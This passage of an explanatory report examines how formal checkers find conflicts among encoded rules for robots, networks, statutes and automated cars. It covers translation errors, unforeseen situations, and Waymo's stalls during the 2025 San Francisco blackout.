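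The check is a 43-line program rather than a general solver. It breaks each sentence into a location, an address block and a verdict of "reachable" or "unreachable", and reports a conflict when the same location and block have both verdicts. Any conflict it reports is real, but it can miss others. For example, a ban on 100.0.0.0/16 contradicts access to 100.0.4.0/24, which lies inside it, but the program misses this because it matches only identical blocks.

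Masood and Nofal combine the check with seven small language models that can run on an operator's own computers. The models vote on whether the requirements conflict, and the check overrides the vote whenever it finds a contradiction. If the vote is too close and the check finds no contradiction, the system sends the question to GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model.

| Method | Correct answers | Questions sent to GPT-5.5 |
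|---|---|---|
| Best small model alone | 84.0% | none |
| Small models with the check | 98.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 100% | all |

The combined system got about seven of the 500 questions wrong. Masood and Nofal report that the check let no wrong answer through, and GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on its own. The errors were therefore probably false alarms from the vote, which the check cannot overrule. The operator accepts slightly lower accuracy to keep 84 percent of its requirements in-house.

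GPT-5.5's perfect score also shows how easy this task is compared with checking the Model Spec. The network requirements have no exceptions, and each contradiction is explicit in the text. In the Model Spec, the checker has to invent a situation where two rules both apply and then rule out every way of reconciling them.

### English and logic as material for a checker

No study has run a prose checker and a solver on the same rules with a known list of conflicts. VeriSpec's 38.5 percent and the network system's 98.6 percent are weak evidence of which approach is better, because the rules differ so much and the percentages measure different things. The comparisons do show where each approach fails.

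Prose suits rules whose meaning depends on context. VeriSpec could take the worked examples in the Model Spec into account, and its search cost about $56. But people need to review its findings, and a report with no conflicts would not prove that the rules have none. VeriSpec would probably also handle exact times poorly, whereas a solver can calculate which alarm times make it impossible for the care robot to comply, and gets the same answer every time.

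The choice of logic also affects accuracy. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares language models that write programs for two kinds of solver. One uses answer set programming, the method behind the check of Austrian road signs. The other uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which handles arithmetic well but has no direct way to express "assume this is false unless something proves it". On a benchmark of rules with exceptions, answer set programming gave the right answer 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for SMT. SMT could outperform answer set programming on puzzles made of fixed constraints.

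Automatic translation can also hide conflicts. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that encodes financial statutes for an SMT solver and tests whether all the provisions can be true together. If they can't, the system revises the encoding until they can. That makes sense when the translation is wrong, but if the statute contradicts itself, the system may remove the contradiction from the encoding. Passing is also weak evidence that the statute has no conflicts, since joint satisfiability is the most lenient test.

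Some systems divide the work between a language model and a solver. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) stores the policy as logic and uses a language model only to extract the facts of each case, such as a passenger's baggage. A solver then works out the answer. In most tests, this was more accurate than putting the policy in a prompt or turning it into ordinary code, and it used about a tenth as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The tests covered question answering and did not measure conflict detection. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) leaves some conditions as text inside the solver's problem and has a language model judge them, so vague words don't need precise definitions.

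A team could use a prose checker to search a long document for conflicts, then encode only the few rules involved in each conflict it reports. The solver would return the exact conditions under which those rules clash, and people would check a handful of translations instead of 405. This would reduce false alarms but would not recover conflicts that the prose checker missed.

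## Whether the encoding says what the rule says

Even a few translations need checking, because a solver works only with the encoding. If the encoding differs from the rule, the solver may report a conflict that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Two of ALMI's rules can be mistranslated in ways that cause these errors.

Rule R3 requires the care robot to call support within 4 minutes of a fall, but forbids calls for 4 minutes if the person doesn't assent. Suppose the encoder leaves out the condition about assent. Every fall then triggers both the duty and the ban, and the ban covers all the time allowed for the call. The checker reports a vacuous conflict that the original rule doesn't contain. Now suppose the encoder encodes R3 correctly but enters the time limit in R2, the smoke-alarm rule, as 2 hours instead of 2 minutes. The robot can then wait for the ban to end before it calls about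 the smoke. The checker finds no conflict, although the original rules contain one.

People are more likely to notice the missing condition than the wrong time limit. The checker's report points them to R3, and someone will ask why the robot can't call for a person who wants help. The error in the keep-right rule for German highways was found this way. The wrong time limit produces no report, so nobody has a reason to reread R2.

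### Several people, one text

Researchers can estimate how often encodings go wrong by giving several people the same text. Lisa Shay and colleagues tried this with speed limits in 2013. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post about the experiment, 52 programmers working separately wrote programs to issue mock speeding tickets from the same record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. The results ranged from no tickets at all to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. If the sensor took one reading per second, ten minutes of speeding could result in 600 tickets or none, depending on the program.

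The design explains some of this spread, which combines disagreement among programmers with differences in their instructions. The programmers were third-year computer science students with two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to apply "the letter of the law", while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

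The students had to decide whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many. That choice changes the penalty but not whether a driver can comply. A decision about tolerance, however, can create a conflict. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit. If another rule required a car on an empty road to drive at the limit, an encoding with no tolerance would make it impossible to obey both rules on a hilly road. A margin of 5 mph, which police officers commonly allow, would remove the conflict.

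These programmers had no legal training, so lawyers might have agreed more. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-week experiment in which legally trained participants (three, according to Research Features) encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. They interpreted some provisions differently and so encoded them differently. Agreement, measured by the similarity of the encoded rules, increased when the participants agreed on the "atoms", or key legal terms, before coding separately.

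A program can hardly compare two encodings that don't share atoms, because it would treat one coder's "notify customer" and another's "send breach letter" as unrelated events. But shared atoms can hide a question of interpretation. In the Singapore data-breach example, coders who agreed on a single "notify customer" event would produce matching encodings without having considered the narrow reading of the ban.

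An experiment with three people can show that legal training doesn't eliminate disagreement, but not how much disagreement to expect with other laws. In a 2023 article on the method, Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley distinguish technical validation from legal alignment, which concerns whether the encoding matches the statute's meaning. They expect the technical part to work in other countries, but alignment depends on how each jurisdiction interprets its statutes. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that people once thought of encoding as a largely literal translation, and that researchers now question whether that produces a good match with the law.

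### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy clause

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, recorded how such mistakes happen. They asked 15 teams to turn a clause of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises people on their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The clause lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel, including child support, debts from fraud, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts consider each debt separately, so someone with a fraud debt and a student loan needs an answer about each.

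| Teams | Tools that handled all three debts correctly | Treatment of "undue hardship" |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 1 of 9 | six repeated the phrase, two used a definition from disability law, one left it out |
| Computer scientist and law student | 1 of 6 | five substituted stricter criteria, one referred users to a lawyer |

Several teams without a law student concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text said. The law students generally understood the clause, but its meaning got lost when they passed it on. One drew a flowchart that ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so the program never asked about student loans.

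The mixed teams' poor results are only weak evidence against involving lawyers. The samples are too small to compare success rates of one in six and one in nine, and the participants were mostly students who had at most five hours. The successful mixed team's method is more informative. Its law student learned how the program's files fitted together and wrote the final instructions in "if" and "else" statements, while the computer scientist kept asking about the law.

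The teams' confidence did not reflect their accuracy. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students would have allowed this, although four would have put their tools on a public advice website.

The law students' substitutions for "undue hardship" also tended to narrow the exception. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. Narrowing an exception this way tends to create false conflicts, because the duty stays in force in more situations, including some where another rule forbids what the duty requires. Encoders who widen an exception will instead tend to hide real conflicts.

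### Translation by program

Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas, in *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, tried to automate much of the translation before current language models were available. They collected driving handbooks from American and Australian states in 2022. Their program looked for keywords such as "if", split each sentence into a condition and a consequence, and reduced each part to a subject, a verb and an object. It extracted 709 rules (708 in their tables). Only 169, about 24 percent, were correct as extracted, and the researchers corrected the other 539 by hand.

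One handbook tells drivers who are in an intersection when they see an emergency vehicle to continue through the intersection. The program left out the condition about the emergency vehicle, so its version of the rule requires every car in an intersection to keep going. This creates a false conflict with the duty to stop when a traffic officer signals, even when no emergency vehicle is present.

Another extracted rule could hide a conflict, although Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues present it as correct. It renders a warning to drivers as "if the car blocks an intersection, it gets a ticket". A reader understands that blocking the intersection is forbidden, but the encoding contains only a penalty, not a prohibition. A checker would therefore find no conflict with a rule that sends the car forward into a full intersection.

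The program also missed whole rules. Ohio's handbook tells drivers to keep to the right half of the road and then lists exceptions, such as when an obstruction forces them to the left. The program couldn't read lists, so it missed both the rule and its exceptions. The researchers compared each extracted rule with the sentence it came from but didn't read the handbooks in full, so their check couldn't reveal a rule that the program never extracted or an exception in another paragraph.

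Language models can read lists and handle more varied wording, but they still mistranslate rules. NOMOS compiles company policies into gates for software agents. Its structural checks found faults in 36 of the 132 rules (27 percent) that a language model proposed for an airline and a retailer. The share of mistranslated rules may be higher, because a rule that named the wrong fare class would pass all of these checks.

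Accuracy on test questions, as in the comparison of solvers for rules with exceptions, also measures faithfulness only indirectly. A program can answer every question correctly and still lack an exception that none of them involves. To measure faithfulness directly, someone who knows the source has to compare its clauses with the encoding, or test the encoding on cases chosen to cover each condition and exception.

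### Two translations compared by a solver

*MANTRA* describes a way to find translation errors without a correct encoding to compare against. A language model reads part of a company manual and produces two formal versions. One is a list of checks for a particular task, such as which tools the agent must call and in what order. The other models the procedure by specifying when each tool call is allowed and what it changes. The method doesn't assume that either version is correct.

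In the paper's main example, an employee requests a monitor that the company has in stock. The agent should check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, without creating a purchase order. A solver then looks at sequences of tool calls up to a fixed length and searches for two kinds of disagreement:

- A sequence passes every check, but the procedure model rules it out. The checks may be too weak, or the model too strict.
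- The procedure model allows a sequence that fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict, or the model too loose.

Suppose the checks require both steps but omit their order. The solver could return a sequence that passes the checks but violates the procedure model because the agent assigns the worker before checking the inventory. The system then revises the two versions and asks a person for help only if it can't resolve the disagreement. Limiting the second search to sequences that fail a single check shows which check to examine.

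The researchers used this method to build 285 tasks in six domains, some with manuals of more than 50 pages, which shows that it can handle long documents. But the solver compares the two versions only with each other, so errors that appear in both can go undetected.

Both versions come from the same extract of the manual, and a language model proposes the cross-references used to assemble it. For example, a later chapter might let staff order a new monitor in an emergency, even if one is in stock. If the language model misses the reference to that chapter, both versions will lack the exception and agree. The solver will also miss any disagreement that appears only in sequences longer than its limit.

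Suppose each of two versions misreads 10 percent of the rules. If the errors were independent, both versions would be wrong on only 1 percent of the rules. If half of each version's errors came from wording that misleads both in the same way, they would agree on a wrong reading of at least 5 percent. The bankruptcy study suggests that people share errors like this, since several teams independently made the same mistaken link between fraud debts and student loans. A solver comparing two of those teams' encodings would have found no disagreement on this point.

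Agreement with the rule's authors is stronger evidence because they can reject a reading that every translator shares. Checking with the authors works best for a robot's operating policy, since they are usually available. A statute has many authors, who may have meant different things, and a court can later adopt a reading that none of them had in mind. Even a single author may not have considered a fall during a fire. Asking about that case is more useful than asking whether the encoding is right, because the author then has to decide what the robot should do.

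### Ways to catch a mistranslation

Westhofen and colleagues (in a workshop volume edited by Borges and colleagues) use the term "congruence problem" for the question of whether a system's reading of a traffic rule matches the legal reading. United Nations regulations require manufacturers to demonstrate that automated cars comply with local traffic rules. A proof based on a mistranslated rule wouldn't demonstrate compliance, however rigorous it was.

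Lawyers may have trouble reviewing the formulas. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on the European data-protection regulation (GDPR), point out that the legal experts who need to validate them are unlikely to know the notation. Plain-language restatements, like those of the German motorway rules, help with interpretation, but someone else still has to turn each sentence into a formula after the lawyers approve it. The law students' flowcharts went wrong at the same step. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, so nobody with legal knowledge checked how the finished program behaved.

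Test cases with known answers let lawyers judge that behaviour without reading code. The bankruptcy study offers some evidence for using them. Every team tested its own tool, but 13 tools still gave wrong or incomplete advice. Escher and colleagues, who knew how courts apply the clause, exposed the faults by testing hypothetical debtors with combinations of different kinds of debt.

The cases also need to include unlawful behaviour. In the R2 example, where the 2-minute limit is mistyped as 2 hours, the encoding still passes a test in which the robot calls one minute after the alarm. A test in which the robot calls after an hour exposes the error, because the encoding accepts the call even though the rule forbids calling that late.

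Linking each encoded rule to its source also lets a reviewer compare the rule with the text it came from. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, argue that the mapping from legal text to rules already contains an implicit explanation of the code. In the driving-handbook project, the researchers found the missing emergency vehicle when they went back to the original sentence. A link can't lead anyone to a rule that the encoding lacks, so a reviewer should also look for source passages with no rule attached, a search that would have turned up Ohio's list of exceptions at once.

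Governments can also write a law and its encoding together, while the wording can still change. If the two differ, the drafters can change either one and explain what they meant. The teams that wrote rules for ALMI and the other robots had this advantage when they reviewed the checker's findings. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists initiatives on machine-readable or executable rules in seven countries, including Australia, France and New Zealand. The list is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show whether joint drafting produces more accurate encodings.

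Joint drafting could also change the law itself. One law student in the bankruptcy study narrowed the vague terms partly because the team wouldn't be able to code them. Drafters under the same pressure might replace "undue hardship" with an income threshold. The statute and the encoding would then match, but some people would have to pay even though a judge would have excused them.

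## What a clean check leaves open in an unbounded world

Even an encoding that matches its rules perfectly can describe only some of the situations a machine will meet. When a checker reports no conflict, the most it can have established is that no history meets all four of these conditions:

- The history contains only events, measurements and objects from the encoding's vocabulary.
- It satisfies the encoding's assumptions about the environment.
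- It stays within the checker's bound on time or on the number of objects.
- It leaves the system with no compliant action.

These checks limit their search because an unlimited one may take too long or never end. Some methods miss conflicts even within these limits, so a clean result from them does not rule out conflicts there.

An automated car is waiting at a junction under two rules. T1 lets it enter only when the light is green. T2 forbids it from holding up the lane for more than 3 minutes. The encoding assumes that the light is always red, amber or green, that it turns green at least every 2 minutes, and that the way is then clear. A checker finds no conflict, because the car never has to wait longer than 2 minutes.

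### Situations outside the check

Now the power fails and the light goes dark. It never turns green, so after 3 minutes the car must break T1 or T2. The checker could not have found this conflict, because the encoding doesn't include a dark light. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), which plans a machine-readable highway code, raises the same problem. It says that if a light is defective or graffiti covers a sign, the car needs another rule or plan, or it may stop forever. Once someone adds "dark" to the possible states of the light, a solver can find the conflict at once. But a solver only combines events that are already encoded, so it can find a conflict caused by a fall and a fire together, even if nobody thought of that combination, but not one caused by a power cut that nobody encoded.

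A check that limits the number of objects can miss a conflict even when its vocabulary is rich enough to express it. Suppose a robot in a care home must stay beside any resident who has fallen until a nurse arrives. A check with one resident finds nothing wrong. If two residents fall in different rooms, the robot can't stay with both.

An encoding may also treat two conditions as exclusive when they can occur together, so the checker never tests the combination. For example, it may allow a traffic light only one colour at a time, but some junctions show a red light and a green arrow for turning traffic together. Alves and Schwammberger describe this pair as a possible conflict, since one rule allows what the other forbids. A car that waits breaks neither rule. But if a third rule requires cars in the turning lane to move off when the arrow appears, they cannot obey both that rule and the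 plain rule "stop at red".

The rules may also depend on an action that the car can't carry out. Suppose cars may cross the line on amber but not on red, and the speed limit is 80 km/h, or about 22 metres per second. A car at the limit covers 89 metres during a 4-second amber. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 104 metres to stop, including one second to react. If it is between 89 and 104 metres from the line when the light turns amber, it can neither stop in time nor cross before red without speeding. On a dry road, with twice the braking, it could stop within about 63 metres and the problem would disappear. If the encoding assumes that "stop" always works, it contains no conflict on either road. Similarly, Alves and Schwammberger leave the size of a safe gap open in their logic because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

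Finally, somebody may change the rules after the check. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). If an operator's own rule sent its cars each night to a depot reachable only by freeway, a restriction like this would immediately conflict with it.

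### Words without a settled boundary

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart later called this feature of general words "open texture". He argued that, besides using loose wording, lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what their aim requires in unforeseen cases. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone has to make a new decision by weighing quiet in the park against the child's enjoyment, because studying the original rule can't settle the question.

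An encoding has to classify every object as a vehicle or not. Suppose the rules ban vehicles from the park but require a delivery robot to take the shortest route, which runs through the park. These rules conflict only if the robot counts as a vehicle. A team that is unsure how to classify an object can run the check both ways, and if neither produces a conflict, the classification doesn't matter for that object. This works only for doubts that someone has noticed.

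Traffic law leaves less room for such doubts than most law does, because drivers have to coordinate quickly. Most Dutch traffic rules are concrete, and the code ranks many of those that clash. Traffic signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and an authorised official's instructions override both. But Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or might do so. This covers conduct that no specific rule mentions, and it creates an unwritten exception to any specific rule when following it would cause danger or obstruction.

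The unwritten exceptions prevent a complete encoding. The duty to keep right, for instance, has exceptions for traffic jams on motorways and for an official's instructions. To work out whether the duty applies, a program also needs a statement that there are no other exceptions, and Article 5 makes that statement false. Courts can also rank rules that the legislature left unranked. Dutch drivers who turn, reverse or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can clash with the general rules on who goes first. No statutory principle resolved the clash, and in 2002 the Supreme Court decided that the rule for these manoeuvres prevails.

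Designers can encode a vague rule without settling its full legal meaning by choosing behaviour that is well inside the law on any reading. This works less well when vague rules favour opposite behaviour, as the two halves of Article 5 do. Suppose that on a certain street only speeds below 30 km/h are clearly safe, and only speeds above 40 km/h clearly avoid obstructing traffic. Each margin is reasonable, but no speed satisfies both, so the cautious encoding contains a conflict that the law itself may not contain. A similar problem arose in practice when Google capped one of its self-driving cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and police in California stopped the car for driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it.

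### Conditions that a learned model scores

Some systems use machine learning to decide what a word in a rule covers. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of a router, a program that decides which language model should answer each question. One rule sends mathematics questions to one model, and another sends science questions to a different one. A learned component scores each question between 0 and 1 for each subject, and a rule applies when the score for its subject passes a threshold.

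Two such rules can apply to the same question even if the person who wrote them thinks of their subjects as separate. In one example, a question about quantum tunnelling scored 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, so with thresholds of 0.5 both rules apply. The mathematics rule has the higher priority, so the question goes to the mathematics model although the science score is far higher. The priority prevents a latent conflict here, but the outcome is wrong, and the existing compiler gave no warning. In access control, a similar overlap between a "researcher" role and a "medical professional" role could give someone permissions that nobody meant to grant.

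What a static check can decide depends on the kind of condition:

- **Exact conditions**, such as whether a word appears or a user belongs to a group, are true or false, and an ordinary solver can check them.
- **Similarity conditions** compare meanings. A model turns each text into a point on a sphere with many dimensions, and the rule applies within a certain angle of a central point. With a threshold of 0.8, the angle is about 37 degrees, so two such regions overlap if their centres are less than about 74 degrees apart.
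- **Classifier conditions** come from a neural network whose boundaries have no such simple shape. Liu and colleagues call conflicts between these undecidable unless one knows the distribution of inputs.

If the regions don't overlap, the similarity test is conclusive because no text can trigger both rules. An overlap shows only that some point on the sphere would trigger both. How often real sentences fall there, if ever, depends on what people write, so the geometry alone doesn't give the probability of a double match, as the paper's theorem suggests.

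The paper gives a short proof sketch for its claim about classifiers, but the claim is strictly too strong. If a fixed classifier reads texts of limited length, a program could in principle try them all. But no computer could finish that search for texts of ordinary length, so the practical conclusion holds. Even a full list of troublesome texts wouldn't show how common they are.

Liu and colleagues' remedy applies to similarity conditions. It makes the subjects compete for shares that add up to 1. Each similarity *s* becomes exp(*s*/*τ*), divided by the sum of these values for all subjects, where a small "temperature" *τ* exaggerates the differences. For similarities of 0.52, 0.89 and 0.31 and a temperature of 0.1, the shares are about 0.02, 0.97 and 0.003, so only the science rule applies. (The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, which don't follow from its formula.)

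The threshold has to be at least one half to guarantee that no more than one subject wins. Liu and colleagues say that anything above 1/*k* is enough for *k* subjects, but if three subjects have shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, two of them are above one third. With a threshold of at least one half, sometimes no subject wins, so the router needs a default.

The remedy assumes that the categories exclude one another and that their central points are far apart. A question about quantum tunnelling belongs to both subjects, and choosing one is harmless if the choice only determines which model answers. Choosing is more dangerous when the rules impose duties. Suppose a care robot sorts messages into "medical emergency" and "request for privacy", and a resident writes that his chest hurts and nobody should come in. If the two categories compete, one switches off the other's rule. The checker then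 reports no conflict, but the resident still needs help and still wants to be left alone. Liu and colleagues also sketch a decision tree that would force the rule author to write a separate branch for questions in both categories. That suits duties better, but they leave it for future work. They report no measurements of how often rules overlap in practice or how well any of their remedies work.

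### Reports of situations that cannot occur

An encoding can also contain too few assumptions. If the traffic-light encoding leaves out the assumption that the light turns green every 2 minutes, the solver will return a history in which the light stays red forever. If the encoding allows any combination of colours, the solver will find a light that is red and green for the same lane. Engineers who read many such reports may stop taking them seriously.

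The check in Liu and colleagues' compiler warns about any two rules that use the same type of learned signal unless one explicitly excludes the other. It doesn't test whether the signals overlap. Ten such rules could produce 45 warnings, one for each pair, even for subjects as unrelated as poetry and tax.

Each assumption that rules out a false alarm also rules out any real case that looks the same. Assuming that a traffic light turns green every 2 minutes, for example, rules out an unrealistic endless red, but also a light stuck on red by a fault. A team can keep the reports it dismisses as a list of the facts on which the clean result depends.

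### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark lights. According to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it could go.

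In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars wait until someone answers their requests, which usually happens soon. At around 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

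The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

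Both documents come from parties with an interest in the outcome, and neither is a regulator's finding. They also disagree in places. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents and thought the true number was higher. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative said at a January hearing that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

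According to Waymo, the cars recognised most dark traffic lights, so perception was not the main problem. There was also a rule for dark lights. But the assumption that a remote worker would answer promptly failed, because it is reasonable for one broken light but not for hundreds at once. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they answer 40 a minute. When 400 cars request help at the same time, the last one waits 10 minutes.

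The cars lacked an adequate rule for a late answer. With a 10-minute wait, "wait for confirmation" also clashes with any rule like T2 that limits how long a car may hold up a lane. Some of the stalled cars could still have lawfully pulled over, as Waymo later told its fleet to do.

Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment written soon after the power cut, notes that remote help can also fail because the wireless network goes down, or because a car might reject the remote worker's suggestion. A rejection could be a direct conflict between rules, if the car must follow the worker's instruction but its own safety rules forbid it.

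### Other incidents on the road

Other reported failures have different causes, and press reports often don't settle which:

- **School buses.** Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, mentions a software recall that Waymo issued in December 2025 because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The law already had a clear rule, and stopping would have satisfied it, so the fault was in the cars' behaviour.
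- **Funeral processions.** Police in Austin say that Waymo cars failed to recognise them, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a review of city documents by the magazine Fast Company. If this second-hand report is right, it describes a perception failure. Dutch law forbids drivers to cut across a funeral procession, but the rule is useless to a car that sees only a line of separate vehicles.
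- **Fireworks and flat batteries.** Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A car without power has no way to obey a rule that requires it to move. The firework could have been outside the system's vocabulary, or the car may simply not have detected it.
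- **Floods.** After a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and updated their software. Engadget reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets and blocked junctions.

The floods come closest to a conflict between rules. A car in a junction with water ahead and traffic behind may be unable to obey both a rule against entering deep water and a rule against blocking the junction. But the reports don't establish that the water was too deep to cross or that the cars couldn't turn onto another road, so a perception failure is just as possible.

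### Whether safeguards can cover the rest

One way to address these limits is to state the conditions under which a system may operate. Regulators call these its operational design domain, which might exclude heavy snow or unmapped roads. This helps by turning an assumption of the check into a condition of use, but the condition can fail while the system is running. In San Francisco, most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A check therefore also needs to cover how a system stops operating when a condition fails, starting with cars that are in the middle of a junction when the traffic lights go out.

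Another reply is to give the system a default action for anything it doesn't understand. For cars, the default is usually to stop, and engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* says Waymo's confirmation checks involve a trade-off between playing it safe, which may obstruct traffic, and driving through a dark traffic light so that other cars can move.

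Rules can forbid stopping too. Dutch law forbids drivers to block a junction or to stop on a railway crossing or in a tunnel. If a police officer orders a driver to stop on a junction, the driver has to break one of two rules, although the Dutch code resolves this conflict by ranking the officer's order higher. For the care robot ALMI, doing nothing when the smoke alarm sounds is no safer a default than stopping is for a car.

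Traffic law often excuses a stop that safety requires, which removes some of these conflicts, but then the car has to judge what safety requires. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard, so that pausing in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't does not count. Designers can also check the default of stopping like any other rule, by using a solver to search for a situation in which stopping breaks another rule. If it finds any, they can add alternatives, such as clearing the junction and then pulling over. The check should cover many cars at once, because a stop that is harmless for one car can trap another, as in the pictures Smith saw of stalled robotaxis blocking one another.

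Designers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs. Waymo says it now has an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark lights, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both address the assumption that failed in December. But a monitor has to act while a lawful option remains. If T2 allows a car to wait for 3 minutes and pulling over takes 30 seconds, the car has to stop waiting for the remote worker within two and a half minutes. A monitor also detects only the problems its designers thought of. For learned conditions, Liu and colleagues suggest tracking how often two rules apply to the same real query, but they have not built this.

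Rerunning the check after each change takes the least effort of these safeguards, at least for small rule sets. The team should also rerun it when a learned component changes, even if the rules stay the same, because the test for overlapping regions applies only to the model tested. But a rerun with the old vocabulary will miss the same events. It also can't show that a repair works on the road, as the second flooding incident after Waymo's update illustrates.

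New events have to come from people who know what goes wrong. San Francisco's agencies ask regulators to require operators to write emergency plans, consult local responders about them and test them in joint exercises. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and says that, after the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, cut the wireless network and block the kerbs with rubble, leaving a car with no signal to obey, nobody to ask and nowhere to pull over. If a team adds those three events to the vocabulary, a checker can search for combinations that leave the car no way to comply.
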